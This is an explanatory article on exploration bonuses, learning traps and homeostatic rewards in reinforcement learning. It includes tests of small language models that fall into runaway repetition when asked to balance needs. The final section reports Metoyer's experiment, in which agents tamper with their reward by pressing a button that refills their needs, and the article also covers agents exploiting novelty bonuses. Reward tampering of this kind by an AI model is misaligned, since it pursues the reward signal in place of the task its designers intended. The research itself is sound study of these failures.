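Some years before that experiment, researchers had built a preference for rarely seen images into game-playing agents, often to cope with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player searches the 24 rooms of the first level for keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

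In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the score alone can reliably reach about 2,500 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. They are in a learning trap, because they keep collecting the nearest rewards and miss the larger return beyond them. In Pitfall, another Atari game, 32 treasures are scattered over 255 rooms and many actions lose a few points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents trained on Pitfall's score learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start, since almost everything else they try loses them points.

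### A bonus that falls with each visit

A count-based novelty bonus adds 1/√n to the reward on the nth visit to a state. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Some researchers use 1/n, which falls faster.

For example, an agent might be in a room where every step now gives a bonus of 0.01, with an unvisited room 20 steps away along an equally familiar corridor. Staying for 20 steps earns 0.2, while walking to the new room earns 0.19 on the way and 1 on arrival. The new room's bonus then falls too, which gives the agent a reason to move on again.

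This works when the source of reward has run out. If the familiar room also gave a task reward of 0.1 per step, staying would earn 2.2 and the agent would do better not to leave. A larger bonus could draw it away for a time, but the bonus would fade while the task reward continued. So a racing boat with a count-based bonus might explore the whole course and still go back to its lagoon.

Counting also fails on raw images, because almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues used a pseudo-count instead. A model estimates how probable each screen is, and the agent measures how much that probability rises after the model trains on the screen once more. A sharp rise means the model has trained on few similar screens, so the pseudo-count is low and the bonus is high. According to Burda and colleagues, this method explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's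 Revenge and had a best score of 6,600.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' own method estimates novelty with two neural networks. The first, called the target, converts each screen into a list of numbers, using random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent sees and learns to reproduce the target's numbers. The bonus for a screen x is the predictor's squared error,

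‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The agent divides this by a running measure of how widely its bonus returns vary, which keeps the bonus on a similar scale throughout training. In a familiar room the predictor has had a lot of practice and the error is small, while in a new room it is large. In a test on handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as the researchers added more examples of that digit.

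The target always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the predictor never has to guess a random outcome. Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with one for failing to predict the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not tell whether its next step would take it across. The agent with the prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, and averaged 400 points.

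The researchers estimated future score and future bonus separately, and let the bonus keep counting after the game ended. If the bonus had stopped when the game ended, the agent would have avoided risky jumps that might lead somewhere new. They did stop counting the score at that point, because otherwise an agent could have collected a reward near the start, deliberately lost the game and repeated this forever.

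Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They scored points along the way because they needed keys to reach new rooms, but they stopped repeating those actions once the actions became familiar. Agents trained on both score and bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO trained on the score alone. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, for a score of 17,500. The method found no positive reward in Pitfall.

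### Dancing with skulls

Once an agent had learned to collect all the rewards it could reach reliably, it often stayed close to things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach. An agent can see an empty room thousands of times in a few minutes, but a narrow escape lasts only a few frames and often ends in death, so the predictor is trained on few examples of it. Because the bonus continued after the game was over, an agent that died lost little future bonus beyond what it missed while getting back.

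By game score this was a learning trap, since better runs found many more points. This is less clear under the combined reward, because the skull may have offered more bonus than a long and dangerous walk to an unexplored room. But if the agent kept returning, the predictor should eventually have learned those screens too, and the bonus would have faded.

The bonus also failed to make agents save their keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door. To open the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points at once. The extra novelty at the end was too distant or too small to outweigh those points, and agents rarely finished the level.

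### Detachment and the archive in Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues describe another failure, which they call detachment. An agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores the first half of the west maze and uses up the bonus there. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the squares leading there now give almost no bonus, just as they would if the whole maze had been explored. The agent's network has also since trained on the east maze and can probably no longer reproduce the route.

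Here the agent misses more of the bonus it is trained to collect, so this is a learning trap even by the standard of its intrinsic reward. A related problem, derailment, occurs when an agent tries to go back but its random exploratory actions prevent it from completing a long, delicate route. If one action in 100 is random and each such action is fatal, the agent completes a 500-step route in about one attempt in 150.

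Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with only a few shades, and treats all screens that give the same picture as one "cell". For each cell, the archive stores a way to get there. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell, favouring those with few visits or recent discoveries nearby. Every cell keeps some chance of selection.
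2. It returns to that cell without any random actions, most simply by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It explores from there at random.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

The archive does not fade, so the algorithm can return to a half-explored maze however long it has spent elsewhere. In a second phase, a neural network learns by imitating the best routes, so that it can play from the screen when the game includes some randomness.

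Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about four times the previous best. When the researchers defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, it averaged 666,474, and its best run scored over 18 million and solved 1,441 levels. On Pitfall, with cells defined only by position and room, it averaged 59,494. No earlier agent trained without demonstrations had scored above zero on that game in tests with randomness.

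These results are only partial evidence about detachment. Go-Explore could restore saved games during training, which the agents it beat did not do and a robot cannot do. It also added an archive and an imitation phase, so the size of the improvement does not show how much of the earlier agents' trouble came from lost frontiers. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the approach beat the best earlier results on every hard-exploration Atari game except one, where both reached the maximum score.

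### A bonus that renews itself

An obvious remedy for detachment is to restore the bonus after a while. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that an agent might then go through the same fruitless cycle again and again. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, nevertheless renewed part of the bonus at the start of every episode. Their bonus is

r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5).

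The episodic part is roughly 1/√n, where n counts similar situations in the current episode only. The factor α is a measure of lifetime novelty, computed by random network distillation, and it shrinks throughout training. A room that is new to the agent can give a bonus of up to 5. After thousands of episodes, the same room still gives about 1 on the first visit of each episode and about 0.5 on the fourth.

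Suppose an agent has time in each episode either to tour 50 rooms or to walk to a goal that gives a reward of 10, and the designer multiplies the novelty bonus by 0.3. If the bonus renews every episode, the tour is always worth 15, so it remains the better choice however well the agent knows the rooms. With a plain count-based bonus, the tour would be worth only 0.15 by the ten-thousandth episode. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that an intrinsic reward that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that common episodic bonuses are not potential-based, so the rule for harmless shaping rewards does not cover them.

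Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus never vanishes and "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained one network to follow 32 policies, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. They measured performance using the policy with a weight of 0, which pursues only the score.

The Pong results show why separate policies were necessary. An agent with a single policy and a bonus weight of 0.3 averaged −9.4, so it usually lost, while the score-only policy from the set of 32 averaged 19.6 out of a possible 21. The separate policies still interfered with each other somewhat because they shared a network. In Breakout, the score-only policy averaged 533 points, compared with 838 for a similar agent trained without a bonus.

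| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, score only | 2,497 | 0 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| R2D2 with random network distillation | 10,400 | −0.5 |
| Never Give Up, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Go-Explore with position and other game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Never Give Up builds on the R2D2 learning algorithm, and both trained on 35 billion frames, so those two rows make the fairest comparison. Renewing the bonus did not change the average score in Montezuma's Revenge. It helped a great deal in Pitfall, where the agent crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first reward. A version without the lifetime factor did even better in Pitfall, scoring 15,200 points, though its results varied widely. The researchers suspect that the game's on-screen timer kept producing false novelty, and that random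 network distillation again drew agents towards danger.

The same group's next agent learns how much to explore. In Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues' *Agent57* (2020), a controller chooses one of the 32 policies for each episode, favouring those that have recently earned high game scores. It therefore chooses a policy that only tours rooms less often, unless the touring leads to points. Agent57 was the first learner to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games; Never Give Up had beaten it on 51. Outside Atari, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues' *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards and found that the combination of episodic and lifetime novelty best prepared agents for new visual tasks.

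### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

Another way to limit side effects is to subtract each bonus later. Under generalized reward matching (GRM), an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 that receives a bonus of 1 might lose 1/0.99, or about 1.01, on the next step. The two cancel after discounting, so the best policy stays the same, as with potential-based shaping. The agent still gets an immediate signal for reaching a new place.

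Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested how this affects behaviour in five small grid worlds. They chose mostly tasks that PPO could learn without a bonus, so that they could compare against ordinary behaviour. They trained agents with a count-based, curiosity or policy-entropy bonus, each with and without GRM, and ran every combination ten times.

Bonuses helped most where the goal was hard to find. In a large room with a locked door, only agents with the count-based bonus learned the task, succeeding in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. In four connected rooms, however, nearly every kind of bonus lowered the average reward. Agents with the entropy or curiosity bonus spent too long wandering inside rooms instead of looking for the goal.

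To measure how differently the agents moved, the researchers compared the share of time each agent spent on every square with that of an agent trained without a bonus. They added up the differences, so 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. GRM brought agents closer to the behaviour of the agent without a bonus in only five of twelve comparisons. GRM's guarantee covers only the best policy, so this result does not contradict it. A high score is also not necessarily bad, because the agent without a bonus was often inefficient. In two of the worlds, the researchers gave the count-based bonus a much smaller weight when they used GRM, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of GRM.

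*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such corrections in Montezuma's Revenge, using random network distillation as the bonus. One earlier method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode. The final penalty has to be large enough to cancel the early bonuses after discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty about 23,000 times its size. Agents trained this way never scored a point. GRM with a delay of one step avoided such large penalties, but its agents still scored significantly less than those trained with the uncorrected bonus. A third method faded the bonus out by the middle of training. Its scores started well, fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered.

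Forbes and colleagues' new method changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions look best. It compares the agent's estimates of future score and future bonus, lowers the bonus for an action that is worse by score, and raises it for a good action that would otherwise rank below a worse one. A version that phased in this correction during training was the only one to beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin. The method's guarantee depends on accurate estimates of future score, which are hardest to get in places the agent has not explored.

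### When the highest bonus brings less information

Even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly may learn less than it could. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and skipping the inspection, which keeps the display on. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

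Inspecting is more informative. After inspecting, an agent could imitate the display by following the known rule. Without inspecting, it can never tell a late alarm from no alarm. But the display produces a greater variety of observations, so the agent earns a larger count-based bonus by watching it. Over 64 steps, keeping the display on gives a total bonus of about 23, compared with at most about 16 after inspecting. Viteri and colleagues prove that for 64 or more steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

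Rewarding changes in belief does not always solve the problem. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. One proposed reward adds up how far the probability of each of the 16 possibilities moves. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875. Learning a single bit earns 1, so the slower and less informative option earns 3. Rewarding information gain correctly favours learning all four. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a more informative policy always has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

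These proofs concern ideal policies in very small environments, and a trained agent might behave differently. They still distinguish this failure from detachment. A better learner or an archive would help an agent find the unexplored half of the west maze, but would make an agent with a count-based bonus more certain to leave the machine uninspected.

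## Rewards that shrink with repetition, and language models asked to keep needs in balance

A count-based bonus falls each time the agent returns to a state. Designers can also make the task reward shrink with each repetition. Economists call this diminishing returns. In the earlier example, reaching a goal ten steps away gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while a two-step loop gives 1 per round. Suppose each round now gives a fixed fraction of the previous round's reward.

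Each round returns the agent to its starting point, where the walk to the goal has a discounted value of 9.14 with γ = 0.99. Another round delays that walk by two steps, which lowers its value by 9.14 × (1 − 0.99²), or 0.182. The round's own reward arrives on its second step, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.99. The agent should therefore go round again as long as the next round's reward is more than about 0.184. The reward only falls with repetition and the loss from delay stays the same, so the agent should never resume after the reward drops below this threshold.

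If each round's reward is 0.9 times the previous one, the 17th round gives 0.185 and the 18th gives 0.167, so the best plan is to complete 17 rounds and then go to the goal. If each reward is half the previous one, the third round gives 0.25 and the fourth gives 0.125, so the agent should stop after three rounds.

| Payment for each round | Best plan | Value of best plan | Looping forever | Straight to the goal |
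|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Loop forever | 49.7 | 49.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 of the last | 17 rounds, then the goal | 13.9 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 of the last | 3 rounds, then the goal | 10.3 | 1.9 | 9.1 |

Diminishing returns limit how long the agent loops, but they don't stop it from looping, because the first round still gives a reward of 1. A more patient agent loops for longer. At γ = 0.999, delay reduces the value of later rewards much less, and with the 0.9 fraction the best plan has 38 rounds.

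As in the episode with a time limit, an agent that sees only its position can't follow such a plan. It does better by walking straight to the goal when the fraction is 0.9, but by looping forever when the fraction is above about 0.91. Shrinking the reward also helps little if the learner has never reached the goal, because it has nothing better to compare with the next round.

### Reward as the relief of a need

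Food becomes less rewarding as an animal eats, and more rewarding again as it gets hungry. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a theory of reward. They describe the animal's condition by a list of quantities, such as its glucose level and body temperature. Each has an ideal value, the set point. The animal's drive D combines its distances from all the set points:

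D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + ...)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive grows. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

With a single need, n = 2 and m = 1, an animal four units short of food has a drive of 16. The first unit it eats lowers the drive to 9 and gives a reward of 7. The next three give 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth would give −1. If the animal stops after the fourth unit and waits until it is four units short again, it loses the 16 it gained by eating. The total reward over the cycle is therefore zero, whereas a fixed reward for every meal would keep adding up.

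This is the change in a potential of −D, and it leaves out γ, as Jeon and colleagues' formula did. Over an unlimited episode, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + ...).

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises its return by reducing its drive early and keeping it low. Keramati and Gutkin proved that for any γ below 1, the policy that collects the most reward also minimises discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last drives. An animal could then come close to starving in between without losing any reward, which Keramati and Gutkin offer as a reason for animals to discount.

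The theory also covers needs that have not yet arisen. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue came. On the ninth day they received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents rewarded for reducing their drive learned the same response.

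The reward is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of how much an action relieves its needs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food partly by taste, before it has any effect on the body, and that very tasty food can therefore lead to overeating. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that the reward is also vulnerable if the agent can reset its needs directly.

### Ceilings, concave rewards and targets

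Designers can limit a reward in several ways, which differ in their effects once the agent has enough. A ceiling gives the full reward for each unit up to a limit and nothing beyond it. A concave reward, such as a logarithm, keeps rising, but by less with each unit. A target penalises both shortage and excess. The table shows the reward for one more unit under a ceiling of 4, under the natural logarithm of one plus the amount held, and under a target of 4 with the squared drive used above.

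| Units already held | Ceiling | Concave reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 | −9 |

At the ceiling, the agent neither gains nor loses by continuing, so it may carry on if nothing else offers reward. Only the target gives it a reason to stop, because overshooting lowers its reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) recommends targets for biological needs, where excess does harm, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as business performance.

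Concave rewards also favour balance between several objectives. Suppose an agent can gather ten units of food and water in total. If its reward is the sum of the two, ten units of food are as good as five of each, and if food is even slightly easier to find, the best policy ignores water. If its reward is √food + √water, ten units of food give 3.2 and five of each give 4.5. The designer has to take the square roots before adding, because √(food + water) would again make the two interchangeable. An agent with the balanced reward may still keep alternating between food and water, but this is repetition its designers would want.

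### Learners on small grids

Pihlakas built small grids to test whether agents can handle such rewards. In the simplest, more food is always better. In others, the agent loses points when its level of food or drink is too low or too high, and in some it can also collect gold and silver without limit. Three standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, had one practice episode and one test episode of 400 steps. The table shows average scores on changing layouts, using the best of three network designs for each learning algorithm.

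| Agent | Unlimited food | Food level | Food and drink levels | Both levels, gold and silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 | −176.47 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 | −173.47 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 | −182.58 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 | −183.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 | −167.60 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 | 16.82 |

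DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect when more food was always better. When they had to keep a level steady, they scored about as badly as an agent acting at random. The handwritten rules show that much better scores were possible, so if the learners trained on these same scores, they were in learning traps.

Some agents appear to have starved instead of overeating. GPT-4o mini's score with two needs is exactly twice its score with one. On fixed layouts, two versions of A2C averaged exactly the same pair of scores, −92.75 and −185.50. An agent that walked to its food would score slightly differently from one layout to another, so these agents probably never ate or drank. GPT-4o mini scored about 18 higher when gold and silver were available, as if it had collected the coins but still neglected both needs.

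### Two needs without a map

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and left only the numbers. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps per test. At each step, the model saw the rules, the current levels, a separate reward for each objective and a full record of its earlier moves. It replied with one or two numbers and no written reasoning. The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives these verdicts:

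| Test | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Failed partially | Failed partially |
| Keep one level near a target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Balance two growing totals | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded when told that balancing pays |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the failures because they begin at different steps and affect different objectives. A count of failed runs would avoid that problem, and without one it is hard to know how typical the published examples are. Some runs succeeded to the end, but models that went wrong usually did not recover.

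In the test with two levels, a random change moves each level at every step, and the model chooses how much to add. The model earns 1 for each unit it adds. If a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 for every unit of the difference. In one run, GPT-4o mini at first kept both levels close to their targets. By step 62, the second level was 48 too high. The model almost stopped adding to it, and the excess fell to 31. From step 67, the model added 5 at nearly every step, and the level finished 131 above its target. The last 5 units earned 5, while the penalty for that level was 1,310. In another run, a model was adding 325 units per step by step 99, and the level was almost 11,000 too high.

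In the balancing test, the model divides up to ten units per step between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. Each total gives a logarithmic reward, and a separate penalty grows with the gap between them. In one run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted its split towards the first total and from step 11 gave it all ten units. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By then, ten more units earned 0.94 on the larger total but would have earned 6.3 on the smaller one. The penalty had reached 460 per step. Even without the penalties, ending with equal totals would have earned about 337, compared with the model's 254.

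Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the behaviour they wanted from the models was also the behaviour that earned the most reward, so the loops were not optimal. As in a learning trap, the models kept a habit that lost them reward. However, their weights were fixed, so training during the test could not have reinforced the habit.

### Maximising, or continuing a pattern?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models to runaway optimisers and suggest that they may fall back on maximising a single quantity when uncertain. They also suggest that the models imitate their own earlier moves. The published logs fit imitation better. Supplies in the two-level test were unlimited, so a model maximising consumption could have requested a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini kept requesting 5.

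In the run where the model's request reached 325 units, its previous request was 320. If the model had started at 5 and raised each request by 5, it would have reached 325 after 65 steps and added 10,725 units, close to the recorded excess of 10,984. In one balancing run with the hint, GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and stayed at 0–10 to the end. It seems to have continued the sequence until it reached the limit. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku settled into a milder pattern, alternating between 5–5 and 6–4 for almost the whole episode.

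A language model writes by continuing the text before it, and here that text included all its previous moves. Each repetition lengthens the pattern, which may make the model more likely to continue it. This could produce the same kind of feedback as training on early successes, but without any reward or change in weights. Pihlakas and Kuriakose link the repetition to a "frequency bias" that Schmied and colleagues found in language models in 2025.

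Imitation alone does not explain why both models coped with a single level when the record was just as long. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the imitation hypothesis but does not answer this question.

Training on summed rewards may also have taught models to treat objectives as interchangeable. The hint's success with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the model had not worked out that diminishing returns make balance worthwhile. But that would not explain why models began with a sensible balance and then lost it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider whether the models' internal activity drifts in a way similar to stress or boredom in people. Confirming this would require measuring that activity.

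Hiding the earlier moves from the model would test the imitation hypothesis directly. The model would lose little information, because the current levels contain almost everything it needs, and if it still drifted, it could not be copying its earlier moves. Letting the models reason in writing would be another useful comparison.

### Shifting training away from mastered rewards

Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models on concave combinations of their objectives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method that works similarly in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. It builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO that compares answers within a group on each reward separately and then adds the results with fixed weights.

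Suppose a model earns one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. In a group of four answers, three are wrong but well formatted, and one is correct but badly formatted. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for format. Each of the others has −0.58 for correctness and 0.58 for format. If the two rewards have equal weights, the advantages cancel for every answer and the model learns nothing from the group, even if it already gets the format right almost every time.

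Wang and colleagues multiply each reward's weight by

(1 − s)ᵃ,

where s is the average reward in the current training batch, as a share of the possible range, and a sets the strength of the effect. If s is 0.95 for format and 0.4 for correctness, then with a = 1 the weights become 0.05 and 0.6. The correct answer now has a combined advantage of 0.95 and each wrong one has −0.32. The factor 1 − s is the slope of s − s²/2, a concave function of the average reward, so a further improvement counts for less as the average rises.

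In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, from two or three training runs per method.

| Training method | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW, which weights rewards by their variability | 47.4% | 855 |
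| Saturation-aware weighting, a = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

GRPO made the answers much shorter but lowered accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. Saturation-aware weighting was the only method in the table to end with higher accuracy than the original model. Its lead over SAW is uncertain, because results for both methods varied by about 2 points between runs.

In other mathematics experiments, with one training run per setting, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7 per cent of cases. On programming problems, its programs passed more tests than GDPO's on three of four benchmarks, but crashed or failed to compile more often on two of those three.

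Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that the model will keep what it has already mastered. The method also assumes that a low average leaves room for improvement. If a reward is faulty or impossible to raise, its average stays low and it keeps a large weight, much as an agent rewarded for its own prediction errors keeps earning reward from a screen of random images.

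## A capped reward that the agent could refill for itself

A reward for relieving needs runs out once the agent has satisfied them, so exploiting it should bring little gain. Metoyer tested this by giving agents a button that satisfied all their needs at once. Pressing the button is tampering because it changes the numbers that determine the reward without advancing the task. Most agents without the button learned their tasks, but almost none with it did, even though solving the task would have earned them more reward.

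### Two tasks, three needs and a button

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 block of squares from its own position. If it succeeds at step t of a possible T, it earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so a 20-step solution in DoorKey earns 0.97. Otherwise it earns no task reward.

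The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means satisfied. It starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g at each step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up any object satisfies the second need completely, and opening or closing a door satisfies the third. In KeyCorridor, only picking up a key and opening the locked door count.

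As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward for a step is the fall in the drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Here the drive D is the sum of the three squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75.

Picking up the key early in an episode gives a reward of about 0.25, because it removes a need of about 0.5. Pressing the button on the first step removes all three needs and gives 0.75. If the agent presses it again ten steps later, with g = 1/160, each need has grown back only to about 0.06, and the reward is about 0.01. In runs without the button, the same action was available but did nothing.

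Metoyer trained the agents with PPO on the sum of the task reward and the need-based reward for 2 million steps at γ = 0.99. The agents could observe their own needs. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes during the last tenth of training.

Some runs left out advantage normalisation, a common step in PPO. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the learner expected. Normalisation rescales the advantages so that every small batch has the same average and spread.

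### The most that the needs can pay

Since the need-based reward is a change in drive, it telescopes. Over an episode of T steps, its discounted total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + ... + γᵀ⁻²D_(T−1)) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T.

The drive is never negative, so no policy can collect more than D₀, which is 0.75. Pressing the button brings later drives down to zero, which moves the total closer to this limit. An agent that fails the task still earns at most 0.75, however often it presses.

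Potential-based shaping with a potential of −D would instead give a reward of Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁. If the potential were zero at the end, every policy would collect exactly 0.75, so the button could not affect which policy was best. Metoyer's formula gives a reward that is smaller at each step by 1 per cent of the new drive, and also subtracts the drive left at the end. The agent can influence both amounts, so pressing the button has some value even for a perfect learner.

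That value is small. Metoyer calculated the optimal policy exactly for a simplified DoorKey grid without the need for new views. With g = 1/160, the best policy pressed once, which added 0.012 to its return. With g = 1/40, it pressed twice, which added 0.048. It reached the goal in both cases.

For the full tasks, Metoyer found the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each and made two plans from it, one with a button press at the start and one with a second press just before the end. At every growth rate used with the button, the better plan returned at least 1.46, almost twice the cap, on every layout. In DoorKey with g = 1/160, the shortest solution returned at least 1.42 without any presses.

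These calculations assume that the agent can see the whole layout, and Metoyer did not work out the best policy for an agent with a limited view. But agents trained without the button had the same view and network, and they learned to solve DoorKey in about 20 steps and almost never used the inert action, so the limited view was not the obstacle. The same policy would have worked in the version with the button. Its task reward alone would have been about 0.80 after discounting, which is above the cap.

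### Near-random agents that collected most of the cap

The table shows how many runs solved each task. Runs with and without the button used the same random seeds within each row.

| Task and setting | With button | Without button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/160, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, g = 1/40, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
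| DoorKey, g = 1/40, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, g = 1/160, normalisation on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Overall, 2 of 80 DoorKey runs solved the task with the button and 71 of 80 solved it without the button. With normalisation on and the task reward alone, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey and all 20 solved KeyCorridor. A need-based reward that the agent could refill for itself was therefore worse than no need-based reward. With normalisation off, no DoorKey run solved the task on the task reward alone, so it is impossible to tell from that setting whether the refillable reward did any harm.

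The agents' policies stayed close to random with the button, rather than becoming fixed on pressing it. With seven actions, the highest possible policy entropy is about 1.95. At the end of training, the typical entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. With g = 1/160, the agents pressed it on 6 per cent of steps with normalisation and 10 per cent without. With g = 1/40, they pressed it on 27 per cent of steps with normalisation and 19 per cent without.

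All 80 DoorKey runs met Metoyer's threshold for repeated tampering, more than five presses per episode. But a random agent would press about 91 times in a full-length episode, so the threshold does little to distinguish tampering from random pressing.

Most of the agents that failed seem to have found the goal by chance and never learned to return to it, rather than learning the task and then abandoning it. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically after about 27,000 steps of training, but in 77 of those it went on to fail. Only 7 of the 77 had ever reached a success rate of 10 per cent and then lost at least half of it. By the end, agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

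Metoyer later replayed the trained policies on the 200 layouts. The policies collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from the needs, but their total return was about 0.7, less than half that of the best solutions. By that comparison they were in a learning trap, although they behaved almost randomly instead of following a fixed routine.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed price from the reward for every press. The table shows DoorKey with g = 1/160 and normalisation on.

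| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

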